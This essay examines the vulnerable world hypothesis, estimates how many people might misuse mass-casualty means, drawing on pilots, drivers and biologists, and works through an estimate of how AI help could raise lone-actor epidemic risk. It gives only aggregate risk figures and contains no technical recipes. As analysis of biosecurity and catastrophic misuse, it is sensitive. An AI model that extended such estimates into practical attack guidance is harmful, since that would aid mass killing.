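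## What follows if very many people can cause mass death

The scarcity of fissile material explains much of why non-state actors have not carried out a nuclear attack. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world without that scarcity, in which Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, found that a bomb needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

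In Bostrom's story, Szilard sees the danger at once, but he cannot persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. Before long any inventive science student could work out the method. The US government might close the country's physics departments, but scientists abroad would make the same discovery, and nobody could rid the world of glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom expects that people would destroy many cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen. In his optimistic version, governments keep control through informers, constant monitoring and on-the-spot executions for possessing banned materials. In the pessimistic version, societies split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

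In the story, people are no more malicious than they are now, and only the physics is different. Bostrom writes, "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard." But the story cannot prove this, because it depends on the assumption that enough people would want to use such a bomb.

### Bostrom's terms

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to his *vulnerable world hypothesis*, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the *semi-anarchic default condition*. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or the loss of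 more than half of world GDP for over a decade.

The semi-anarchic default condition is the current state of the world, which has three features. Governments cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit a crime that almost everyone condemns. Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital interests conflict. People's motives vary widely, and while many people are largely self-interested, a few, called the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

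A *Type-1 vulnerability* exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in this default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. This is the type that mainly concerns non-state actors. Bostrom's other types involve states, mass behaviour such as burning fossil fuels, and accidents. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

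### Easy attacks and destructive ones

An attack can be harder to carry out and still threaten civilisation if it is more destructive. Bostrom illustrates this with three scenarios. In "very easy nukes", anyone can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, which would certainly be a Type-1 vulnerability. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky device of a few kilotons. Most cities might then survive, although a group like Aum Shinrikyo would be far more dangerous than it was. In "moderately easy bio-doom", five semi-skilled people also need a year, but they produce a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release, and Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

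Killing 1.2 billion people would take roughly 12,000 successful attacks if each killed 100,000 people, 120 if each killed 10 million, and one if it killed all 1.2 billion. The economic threshold could be reached sooner, because losing a few hundred large cities might halve world output long before deaths reached 15 per cent of the world's population.

These attackers would not have to cooperate, or even want civilisation to end. An extortionist, someone seeking revenge and someone suffering from delusions could each destroy one city. So when each attack does limited damage, the number of people who would use the weapon for any reason matters more than the number who want everyone dead.

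### The arithmetic of large numbers

Let N be the number of people able to carry out a given attack, p their propensity (the share who try in a year), and s the share of attempts that succeed. The expected number of successful attacks per year is N × p × s. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is:

1 − e^(−Nps)

The table sets p at one in a million.

| Capable people (N) | Expected attempts per year | Yearly chance of a success if every attempt works (s = 1) | Yearly chance if 1 attempt in 100 works (s = 0.01) |
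|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% |

The value of p here is only an illustration. Bostrom uses a similar number for a different quantity, the share of people in an apocalyptic residual that no threat of punishment would deter. He finds it plausible that this share is more than one in a million. In a world of 8 billion people, one in a million is 8,000. If each of them attacked once in 40 years, there would be 200 attempts a year, which is a yearly propensity of only one in 40 million.

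Bostrom offers no data for his figure. He relies on the diversity of human character and on the law of large numbers, by which he means that even a tiny share of a huge population is a lot of people. These are good reasons to expect the residual to contain somebody, but we can't tell from them whether the share is one in a million or one in a billion. If a billion people were capable, the residual would be a thousand people at the first rate and one person at the second.

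N, p and s are interchangeable in the formula, so if a hundred times as many people become capable, a hundredfold drop in the success rate cancels the effect. The benefit of reducing p depends on how many people are capable. With a million capable people and a 1 per cent success rate, halving p halves the yearly risk, from 1 to 0.5 per cent. With a billion capable people and the same success rate, halving p lowers the risk only from 99.995 to 99.3 per cent. It would still cut the expected number of attacks from ten to five, which would save many lives if each attack killed a limited number of people. But if a single success could end civilisation, halving p would barely help, and p would have to fall to one in a billion for the yearly risk to be 1 per cent.

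Bostrom similarly estimates that changing people's motives enough to halve the apocalyptic residual might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. We do not know how many members of this residual it would take to devastate civilisation with some future technology, so he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the number required lies between its old size and its new one, a gap of 0.3 powers of ten. That gap is 10 per cent of a range covering three powers of ten, and 5 per cent of a range covering six.

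The philosopher Émile Torres (2016) argues in *Who would destroy the world?* that researchers have focused too much on weapons and too little on the people who might use them. Torres compares a world of peaceful people, nearly all of whom have access to world-destroying weapons, with a world of psychopaths that contains only one such weapon, and judges the second more dangerous. That is correct if none of the peaceful people would ever choose to use the weapons. But a single exception could carry out a deliberate attack, and a population of billions would probably include at least one.

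Torres also points out that accidents could be deadlier than malice. If 500 people each had a 1 per cent chance per decade of setting off a doomsday device by mistake, the chance of at least one such accident in a decade would be 99 per cent. The same formula applies to accidents as to misuse, and the result is just as sensitive to the assumed rate. If each person's chance were one in a million per year, the risk over a decade would be 0.5 per cent.

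### Where the formula misleads

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but attackers copy each other and organisations run campaigns. Suppose successful attacks average one a year but all fall in one year out of ten, with ten expected in that year. The chance of an attack in a randomly chosen year is then about 10 per cent, instead of the 63 per cent it would be if attempts were independent. Long periods without an attack would be normal, and people might mistake them for safety.

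Uncertainty about p has the same effect, so putting an average guess into the formula exaggerates the chance of at least one attack. Someone might think there is a 10 per cent chance that p is one in 100,000 and a 90 per cent chance that it is practically zero, which averages to one in a million. With a million capable people and s equal to 1, the formula turns that average into a 63 per cent chance of an attack next year, but the chance is 10 per cent when the two possibilities are calculated separately.

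Publicity can also change p. Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack of this kind, people everywhere would know of the option. If each successful attack inspires half of another on average, the total doubles, since 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on equals 2. If each inspires 0.9 of another, the total is ten times as high, and at 1 or more the attacks continue until something else stops them. A conspicuous failure could discourage further attempts, as Aum's may have done.

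N and s would also change after the first attack, because governments would restrict materials, arrest suspects and build defences. The formula therefore estimates the chance of a first attack better than the number of attacks over a decade. How much the government response helps depends on the weapon, because a society can learn from the loss of one city but may not get the chance if the first attack kills billions.

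The factors can also affect one another. The last people to become capable are usually the least skilled, so s tends to fall as N grows, while p may rise once training no longer filters who becomes capable.

### People who want everyone dead

In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) asks who would press a button that caused human extinction if everyone had one. Such a person would have to be suicidal and also *omnicidal*, wanting every other human dead. This excludes states and political terrorists, who want to change the world and live in it. It also excludes most suicide bombers, who die for a group they hope will survive.

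One of Torres's five types of agent is a superintelligent machine, which would be an agent in its own right and not a tool that people misuse. The other four are human:

- apocalyptic terrorists, who believe that destroying the world will save it;
- ecoterrorists who think the biosphere can survive only if humanity does not;
- negative utilitarians, who want above all to minimise suffering, and some of whom might conclude that nobody would suffer if nobody existed;
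- idiosyncratic agents with a private grievance or a wish to kill as many people as possible before they die.

Torres thinks the idiosyncratic type may have the most potential members. The main example is the 1999 massacre at Columbine High School, in which two teenagers killed 13 people. Bombs they had planted failed to explode but could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria. Torres thinks the two would plausibly have pressed a doomsday button if they had hated the whole world as they hated their schoolmates. But their hatred had a local target, so the case is weak evidence of a wish for extinction. It does show that killers can want to kill far more people than they do.

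In a later chapter, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) separates what such people want to achieve from why they want it. The possible aims are to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, trigger a global war, or cause extinction. Kaczynski wanted civilisation to collapse but did not want humanity to die out. Aum hoped to start an apocalyptic war, after which Asahara would emerge as a new Christ. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* describes RISE, a Chicago group of the 1970s that wanted to wipe out humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of environmentally minded revolutionaries. Neither Aum nor RISE meets Torres's test for omnicide, because both expected some people to survive, but either would have far exceeded Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold if it had succeeded.

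Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, examine whether terrorists could destroy humanity. Like Bostrom, they argue from large numbers that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people would almost certainly choose to exterminate humanity. However, killing everyone is currently much harder for one person than for a group, and nearly all of a group's members would have to want it. People join ordinary terrorist groups out of family loyalty, love or a taste for excitement, but these motives are unlikely to make anyone accept the end of the world. The group would therefore need a shared ideology, and few ideologies call for human extinction.

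Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three ideologies that might motivate mass killing: the belief that a corrupt world has to perish before a better one can begin, extreme environmentalism, and strong negative utilitarianism. Many believers in a coming apocalypse are content to wait for it, and Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no non-state actor that has explicitly adopted negative utilitarianism. Some extreme environmentalists have expressed a wish for mass death. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola, for example, said he would sacrifice himself without hesitation if pressing a button meant that millions of people would die. Such statements are poor evidence of how many people would act, because people can make them without having the means to carry them out.

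Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause human extinction or a global collapse in the near to medium term. Causing either one directly would take extraordinary capability. Terrorists could not plausibly obtain enough nuclear weapons themselves, so they would have to provoke a war between nuclear states. A weaker group might sabotage humanity's response to another disaster, such as an approaching asteroid, but the group would have to act at exactly the right time.

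This conclusion is compatible with Bostrom's hypothesis, which is about technologies that may not exist yet. Much of the reassurance comes from attackers needing a group, and that restraint would disappear if a new tool let one person do the work of several.

### Whether the world is becoming more vulnerable

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts the common claim that small groups can do more and more damage through guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes. He had not seen a data series that showed such a trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claims that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons and the AK-47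 rifle were about equal in lethality per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

Hanson's argument is a good reply to anyone who says the trend is already visible. It is a weaker reply to Bostrom, who needs only one sufficiently dangerous invention, which might not be part of any trend. For example, a 1940 chart of explosives would not have predicted the Hiroshima bomb. Hanson also wrote before general AI models could give expert-level help, so the data he had in mind cannot show what these models will change.

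The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the hypothesis more seriously. He places it on a continuum with a Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if governance stays as it is. The key question is whether there are "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap, simple instructions for immense destruction that governments could hardly control. Nielsen thinks many enthusiasts for technology assume there are none. Such assumptions can be wrong even when experts make them. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, insisted as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off.

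Nielsen also calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices, so energy is not what makes a nuclear weapon expensive. No one knows of an easy way to release that energy in an explosion, but its low cost makes Bostrom's story a little less far-fetched.

Nielsen disputes the common reassurance that if some ruinous process were easy, it would already have happened in nature. He argues that natural processes have randomly produced only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas a person who understands the science can look in the right place. He imagines a planet with sands of magnesium under an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire, and would think one impossible until they learned enough chemistry to start a fire that consumed everything. He has not checked this example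 in detail, and he accepts that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual scientific way. His argument is a reason to keep an open mind about recipes for ruin, but it does not establish how likely they are.

### Whether defence keeps up

Another objection is that the technology that helps attackers also helps defenders. Nielsen's analysis partly supports this, because he argues that an invention's danger depends on what surrounds it. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, a fire service and building laws, and whether a pathogen causes a pandemic depends partly on people's immunity.

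Under the formula, a defence that stops 99 out of 100 attempts would cut the yearly risk from a million capable people from 63 to 1 per cent, but the risk from a billion would stay close to 100 per cent. A defence can also reduce the deaths from attacks that succeed. If each successful attack killed 100,000 people instead of 10 million, it would take 12,000 of them instead of 120 to kill 1.2 billion people.

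Defences may not arrive in time. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls *differential technological development*, but warns that defending against some weapons may always be much harder than attacking with them. Nielsen adds that markets supply too little protection, because people who pay nothing for it still benefit. He suggests taxing the harms that AI companies cause, much as governments tax pollution.

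### The price of surveillance

If defence is not enough, Bostrom thinks governments would have to stop nearly every attacker in advance. If there were a thousand attempts a year that would otherwise succeed, police who stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss about one. To show what near-perfect prevention might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings, and officers would review anything suspicious and could send police or a drone. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

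Such a system has more serious drawbacks than its financial cost. Bostrom acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion and make people afraid to say or do anything unpopular. He thinks strong global governance might also be necessary, because some countries might refuse to take part. But a bad world government could be impossible to remove.

Errors would also do serious harm. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people were plotters, a system would have to catch all of them and wrongly accuse only one in 10,000 of everyone else to achieve even that ratio, and it would still imprison 800,000 innocent people.

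Hanson objects that Bostrom looks harder for new advantages of stronger governance than for new disadvantages. He also warns against basing policy on unlikely extreme cases, which existing institutions handle especially badly. Nielsen thinks it is not at all clear that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks, and suspects that there are other solutions. He would still like researchers to explore "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while giving very strong guarantees of privacy and liberty. He offers no design, but notes that past surveillance systems usually had little outside oversight, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

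Bostrom does not say that governments should build the Panopticon now. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, one commenter complains that critics often miss this, and also miss that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single misuse could kill billions. This slightly understates Bostrom's position, since he also says civilisation would need mass surveillance to have any general ability to cope with inventions that make mass destruction easy. He leaves open whether that ability would be worth having on balance.

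A surveillance system of this kind would take years to build, but if someone published an easy method of causing mass death online, there might be only days or hours of warning. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but he admits that this could make oppression more likely.

While a dangerous technology still requires special skills or equipment, a less drastic measure is to screen the people who seek access to it. If only the staff of certain laboratories could use it, Bostrom thinks closer screening of job applicants could meaningfully reduce the risk for the first few years. This protection would end once people outside those laboratories could use it too.

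## How often people misuse lethal means they already have

Bostrom's figure of one in a million is a guess, because nobody has measured what share of people would use a weapon of mass death if they had one. But many people can already kill many strangers. An airline pilot can kill everyone on board, a driver can kill dozens of pedestrians, and some trained biologists could probably make a biological weapon. Their behaviour is the closest we have to a direct measure of how likely people are to use such means.

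### Airline pilots

An airline pilot can deliberately crash a passenger flight without an accomplice or any equipment beyond the aircraft. The table lists ten passenger flights since 1980 that a pilot deliberately crashed or tried to crash, or may have. It excludes hijackings, stolen aircraft and small private planes, and its death counts include the pilots.

| Year | Flight | Deaths | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
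| 1982 | Japan Air Lines 350 | 24 | Deliberate act by the captain, who survived |
| 1994 | Royal Air Maroc 630 | 44 | Investigators found it deliberate |
| 1997 | SilkAir 185 | 104 | Disputed: US investigators blamed a pilot, Indonesian investigators reached no conclusion |
| 1999 | EgyptAir 990 | 217 | Disputed: US investigators blamed the relief first officer, Egypt blamed a mechanical fault |
| 2013 | LAM Mozambique 470 | 33 | Investigators found it deliberate |
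| 2014 | Malaysia Airlines 370 | 239 | Unresolved: nobody has found the flight recorders |
| 2015 | Germanwings 9525 | 150 | Investigators found it deliberate |
| 2022 | China Eastern 5735 | 132 | Unresolved: no final report |
| 2025 | Air India 171 | 260 | Unresolved: no final report |
| 2026 | flydubai 1073 | 0 | Failed attempt, according to prosecutors |

The evidence on two of the unresolved crashes has grown stronger. The Straits Times' *Probe into fatal China Eastern plane crash* reports American data showing that the China Eastern jet's fuel switches moved to "cutoff" at cruising altitude. A pilot has to move these switches on purpose, according to AVweb's *NTSB Data Points To Fuel Cutoff In Deadly China Eastern 737 Crash*, but the American investigators left it to China to determine the cause. On the Air India flight, both switches moved to "cutoff" three seconds after take-off, according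 to Hindustan Times' *China's 2022 plane crash detail brings lens back on fuel switch*. Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026) reports that by July 2026 investigators had found no defect in the switches' locking mechanism.

Righetti uses an industry estimate of about 333,000 airline pilots worldwide, which would make 10 million pilot-years over the 30 years from 1997 to 2026. The three clearest cases in that period (LAM, Germanwings and flydubai) give a rate of 0.3 per million pilot-years. Adding the two disputed crashes raises it to 0.5, and also adding the three unresolved ones raises it to 0.8. These rates are probably too low, because the estimate dates from 2020 and there were fewer pilots in the 1990s. With an average of 200,000 pilots, the range would be 0.5 to 1.3 per million.

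Pilots are also not a random sample of the public. They go through rigorous selection and then yearly medical reviews, as *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster* describes. An unscreened group with the same power might misuse it more often. But a pilot who wants to crash has the means every working day and needs only a few minutes, whereas most other ways of killing a hundred people take preparation.

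A bigger difficulty is that most of these pilots probably wanted to die more than they wanted to kill. The Germanwings co-pilot was in a psychotic depressive episode that had begun the year before. Someone in that state might kill 149 others while killing himself and still have no interest in spending months on a weapon. People who kill others and then themselves usually kill relatives or close acquaintances, and *On doctors’ accountability and flight deck safety* notes that killing strangers in this way is rare. It cites a Swiss rate of one offender per million people in 2001. The pilots' rate is similar, although most of their victims were strangers who happened to be on board.

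### A co-pilot who planned for years

On 30 September 2026 the co-pilot of a flydubai flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv attacked the captain with the cockpit's emergency axe. The plane carried 172 people, according to NPR's *FlyDubai attacker intended to crash plane into Tel Aviv airport, investigation finds* (2026). The wounded captain opened the cockpit door, and passengers and crew overpowered the attacker. The Korea Times' *Flydubai co-pilot planned suicide attack on Tel Aviv airport* (2026) reports that the top prosecutor of the United Arab Emirates found that the co-pilot was inspired by the attacks of 11 September 2001 and wanted "the greatest possible loss of life".

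The prosecutor traced the co-pilot's extremism back almost a decade, to his time as a student in Australia. According to Hindustan Times' *FlyDubai co-pilot meant to crash plane into Israel's largest airport*, he confessed that the plan was linked to his decision to become a pilot. He used two earlier flights to Tel Aviv to learn the route. He had passed all the checks his employer required, and none revealed his views.

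No court has tested these findings. If they are right, he had the motive first and acquired the capability in order to act on it, so his long training was part of the plot and did not filter him out. He is also the only pilot in the table with a known aim of killing as many people as possible. One such case in 10 million pilot-years is a rate of 0.1 per million, though this rate rests on a single event.

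### Drivers

More than a billion people can drive, and driving into a crowd takes no special skill. In July 2016 a man killed 86 people with a lorry in Nice. Over the next fourteen months, attackers drove into pedestrians in Berlin, London, Stockholm and Barcelona. Later attackers' motives varied. The driver who killed 35 people in Zhuhai, China, in November 2024 was apparently angry about his divorce settlement, while the man who killed 14 in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 supported the Islamic State.

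Counts of vehicle attacks vary because some leave out attacks over personal grudges or attacks in which nobody died. But the rate must be very low by any definition, since even a hundred attacks a year would be only one for every ten million drivers.

The timing of the attacks is more informative than their rate. People had been able to drive lorries into crowds for a century, and al-Qaeda's English-language magazine had recommended the method in 2010. Attackers had used it before the Nice attack, but the run of deadly attacks in European cities came afterwards, though the method had become no easier. Imitation is a likely reason, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the Islamic State's own calls for such attacks, which reached many sympathisers in the same years.

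There is some evidence of imitation among pilots too. *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the General Aviation Increased for One-Year Period* found that the risk of suicide by private pilots in the United States was 3.68 times as high in the year after 11 September 2001. One pilot, a teenager who praised Osama bin Laden in his suicide note, flew into an office tower in Tampa and killed only himself.

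The evidence from the Germanwings crash is much weaker. *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident* counts three suicides among 454 fatal American air accidents in the two years after the crash, compared with six among 1,292 in the five years before. At the earlier rate there would have been about two, so the apparent rise is one extra case. The nine pilots killed only one passenger in total.

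Righetti notes that the COVID-19 pandemic does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to al-Qaeda or the Islamic State. That is mildly reassuring, but the pandemic had no attacker for them to copy. A successful biological attack would give them one, as the Nice truck attack did.

### Trained biologists

Few people have used biology to kill, although American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the field each year, according to Transformer. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI interviewed biosecurity professionals to find out why, and counted only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. Biologists therefore look far more restrained than pilots, but only if most biologists could carry out an attack.

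Two experts estimated for Olvera how many Americans have the means to misuse the genetic code of viruses. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and 1.5 to 3 times as many with the private sector included. Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network started with 400,000 to 700,000 people, then narrowed this to 40 to 70 by counting only those with scarce skills, equipment and the chance to work unsupervised for a long time.

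Suppose that these people were as likely to attempt an attack as pilots are to crash a plane, which is 0.5 per million a year, and that their number had stayed constant for 40 years.

| Who counts as capable | Number of people | Expected attempts in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in Montague's starting group (lower figure) | 400,000 | 8 |
| Sharkey's estimate, with the private sector | 9,000 to 30,000 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
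| Montague's final estimate | 40 to 70 | about 0.001 |

If either expert's final estimate is right, we would expect to see no attempts even if biologists were as dangerous as pilots. The biologists' record is good evidence of restraint only if hundreds of thousands of them are capable, which both experts reject. The anthrax letters are hard to include in this calculation because they required different skills. Failed or abandoned attempts may also have gone unnoticed.

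According to Righetti, specialists might be more inclined than other people to attack because they are more aware that a biological attack is an option and have a better chance of success. Someone who expects a year of work and a 1 per cent chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months and a 20 per cent chance.

### Other comparisons for the share who would try

Righetti needed a figure for propensity in his study of lone actors who might try to start an epidemic. He counted someone as trying only if they put in at least a month of serious effort in a given year, because the laboratory work would take at least that long. Nobody has records of such people, so he compared them with people who did something similar or equally extreme.

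| Comparison group | Rate per person per year |
|---|---|
| Airline pilots who killed or tried to kill their passengers, 1970–2024 | 1 in 3 million |
| American serial killers, from the 1980s peak to the early 2010s | 1 in 3 million, falling to 1 in 20 million |
| American mass shootings, 1976–2018 | 1 in 12 million |
| Mass shootings in public places only | 1 in 66 million |
| Science graduates who sought a biological weapon, 1993–2024 | about 1 in 100 million |
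| Plots to assassinate a US president since the Second World War | 1 in 400 million |
| Graduates in past plots who might have chosen a pandemic weapon | about 1 in 450 million |

The most common of these acts is more than a hundred times as frequent as the rarest. Righetti thinks attempts to start an epidemic are probably at least ten times rarer than murder by pilots, mass shootings or serial killing. The other rows are closer to his subject, but they depend on a handful of cases and on his judgement of what those people would have done with better technology.

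His main text and appendix also give different rates for plots against presidents. In the main text he gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million, and treats this as a fair guide to epidemic terrorism. The appendix gives one plot per 400 million, which is right, since 32 plots in nearly 80 years among some 175 million adults is one per 430 million person-years. The main text therefore overstates the rate by a factor of about 30.

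He also estimated how many Americans hold beliefs whose extreme versions might justify mass death, then applied the rate at which other extremists turn to violence. The median was one attempt per 2.1 billion person-years, with a plausible range of 120 million to 38 billion. He thinks this rate is too low because it leaves out people who act without an ideology. A survey of biosecurity experts and skilled forecasters gave rates he found too high to believe. Two respondents said one specialist in a thousand would make an attempt each year.

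His best guesses in the main text are 0.3 per million a year for biologists with doctorates and laboratory skills, 0.03 for other science graduates and 0.01 for everyone else, each with a range that spans a factor of 100. In the appendix, his best guess for an average person is about 0.001 per million, a tenth of the lowest figure in the main text.

Public records probably miss many attempts, because police foil some plots quietly and other plotters give up. For one poison, known American cases suggest about one attempt every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that the real number was more than ten a year. If they are right, public records include at most about one attempt in 30.

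### Whether killers would bother

All of these comparisons depend on the rate of one kind of killing being some guide to the rate of another. Amodei gives a reason to doubt this, which he calls the best objection to his own argument. AI may be able to help people make biological weapons, he concedes, but the people it would help most may not want them. A pathogen could infect the attacker and is hard to aim at chosen victims. It also does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and most disturbed individuals may lack the patience for months of work, even with an AI guiding them.

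Olvera strengthens the objection by arguing that attackers cannot control when or where a virus spreads and would find it hard to vaccinate their own side in secret. She adds that AI also makes conventional attacks easier to plan, so attackers may continue to prefer familiar weapons. But she accepts that this could change, for example if automated laboratories reduced the skill required or if economic upheaval left more people aggrieved.

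Amodei replies that this is "very flimsy protection to rely on". The motives of disturbed people can change for any reason or none, and ideological terrorists are often willing to spend a long time on a plot, as the hijackers of 11 September did. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible will eventually think of biological weapons, and one such person could be enough. He also worries that advances in biology may make it possible to target people of a particular ancestry, which would give some attackers a new reason to use such weapons. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as the means become widely available, but he is concerned about the total risk across millions of people over several years.

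Vehicle attacks provide evidence for both sides. The drivers chose a method that takes minutes, needs no training and lets the attacker pick the place, as the objection predicts. But these attacks also show that a method can be rarely used for decades and then become popular without any change in technology. A lack of interest in biological weapons today is therefore weak evidence about interest in ten years' time.

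Most of the pilots also acted on an opportunity their job gave them, which fits the objection. But if the prosecutor is right, the flydubai co-pilot spent years becoming a pilot so that he could carry out an attack, which would mean that impatience doesn't stop everyone. Even so, he chose a plane, a weapon he could aim and whose effects he could see. The evidence on biologists doesn't settle the matter, because too few of them seem to have had the means.

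The objection implies more or less protection depending on which group future attackers resemble. If AI made ten million people capable of a biological attack, five of them would try each year at the pilots' rate of 0.5 per million. At the rate of public mass shootings, there would be one attempt every six or seven years, and at the rate of plots against presidents, one every 40 years. Somebody would eventually try in all three cases, as Amodei expects, but governments would have far longer to build defences at the lowest rate than at the highest.

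## A worked estimate for AI and biological attacks

Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, combined his estimates of propensity with several others to calculate how much AI might raise the risk that a lone actor starts an epidemic. He counts up to five people as a lone actor if no organisation or government directs them. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a contagious disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

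His model leaves out states, larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, and weapons that do not spread from person to person. He therefore suggests treating the results as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI of a given ability.

### Six factors

The model multiplies six numbers:

people × laboratory success × operational success × radicalisation × escalation × deaths per epidemic

The first three give the number of capable people. Righetti calls propensity "radicalisation". Escalation is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic. He makes separate estimates for people with a laboratory-based biology PhD, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else.

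| Best guesses for today | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People worldwide who could afford the equipment | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Share of those who could also carry out the rest of the attack | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Capable people (product of the rows above) | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
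| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The head counts are the most reliable of these numbers, because they start from American degree statistics. The chances of laboratory success are much less certain. Some experts told Righetti that even a biology PhD would struggle with a virus outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. In an earlier study, twelve experts put the chance of success at no more than 5 per cent for novices and 55 to 75 per cent for highly skilled people. A larger survey implied about 1 per cent for science graduates and 11 per cent for PhDs.

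Operational success covers everything outside the laboratory work, including getting materials and avoiding the police. The summary table labels this row as the share of people caught or stopped, but the calculation uses the figures as success rates. These rates apply only to people who have already succeeded in the laboratory, who are probably more capable than average at other things too. Estimating the rates for this group avoids the mistake in Mueller's calculation for nuclear terrorism, which treated twenty barriers as independent.

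For escalation, Righetti assumes a 40 per cent chance that some already known virus could cause an epidemic, a 50 per cent chance that the attacker chooses it, and an 80 per cent chance that it then spreads. These multiply to 16 per cent, which he rounds up to 20. The experts he surveyed split into two camps on whether any such virus is known. He uses natural epidemics to estimate an average of 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

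### The risk without further help from AI

Multiplying the best guesses gives 97,500 capable people worldwide and about one successful release every 130 years. If each successful release has a 20 per cent chance of escalating into an epidemic, the yearly probability of an epidemic is 0.15 per cent.

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Righetti repeated the calculation 100,000 times, drawing each input at random from a range. The simulations gave 89,000 capable people, with a 90 per cent interval from 23,000 to 405,000. The yearly risk was again 0.15 per cent, with an interval from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent.

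He puts expected deaths at 2,000 a year, with an interval from 146 to 35,000. However, 2,000 is the median of his simulations, and expected deaths should be the average, which is higher because a few simulations have very high death tolls. If the results have the skewed shape he assumes for most of the inputs, the average is roughly four times the median. The yearly probabilities also appear to be medians, and their averages would be a little over twice as high.

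The model can be partly checked by comparing the number of attempts it implies with the number on record. If people who would fail are as likely to try as people who would succeed, the inputs imply two or three serious attempts a year worldwide, or about 80 between 1993 and 2024. Three-quarters would come from people without a science degree. A database that Righetti uses lists only 13 cases in that period of people pursuing biological agents other than toxins. Many attempts may have gone unnoticed, as he suspects, but his estimate of how likely untrained people are to try may also be too high. Such an error would hardly affect the estimate of today's risk, since untrained people contribute only about 3 per cent of it, but it would matter more once AI has made many of them capable of succeeding.

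### The risk with the specified AI help

Righetti's main scenario assumes that a randomised trial finds that AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make a known virus within three months. It also assumes that a panel chosen by the US national security community judges that AI enables such graduates to write satisfactory attack plans, and that nobody adds any safeguards.

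He raises laboratory success to 40 per cent for PhDs, 11 per cent for science graduates and 1 per cent for others. He also doubles propensity in the two less skilled groups, because more people might try if they knew that AI had improved their chances. He leaves operational success unchanged.

| Best guesses with AI help | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable people | 39,000 | 572,000 | 520,000 |
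| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Share of the total risk today | 76% | 20% | 3% |
| Share of the total risk with AI help | 21% | 61% | 18% |

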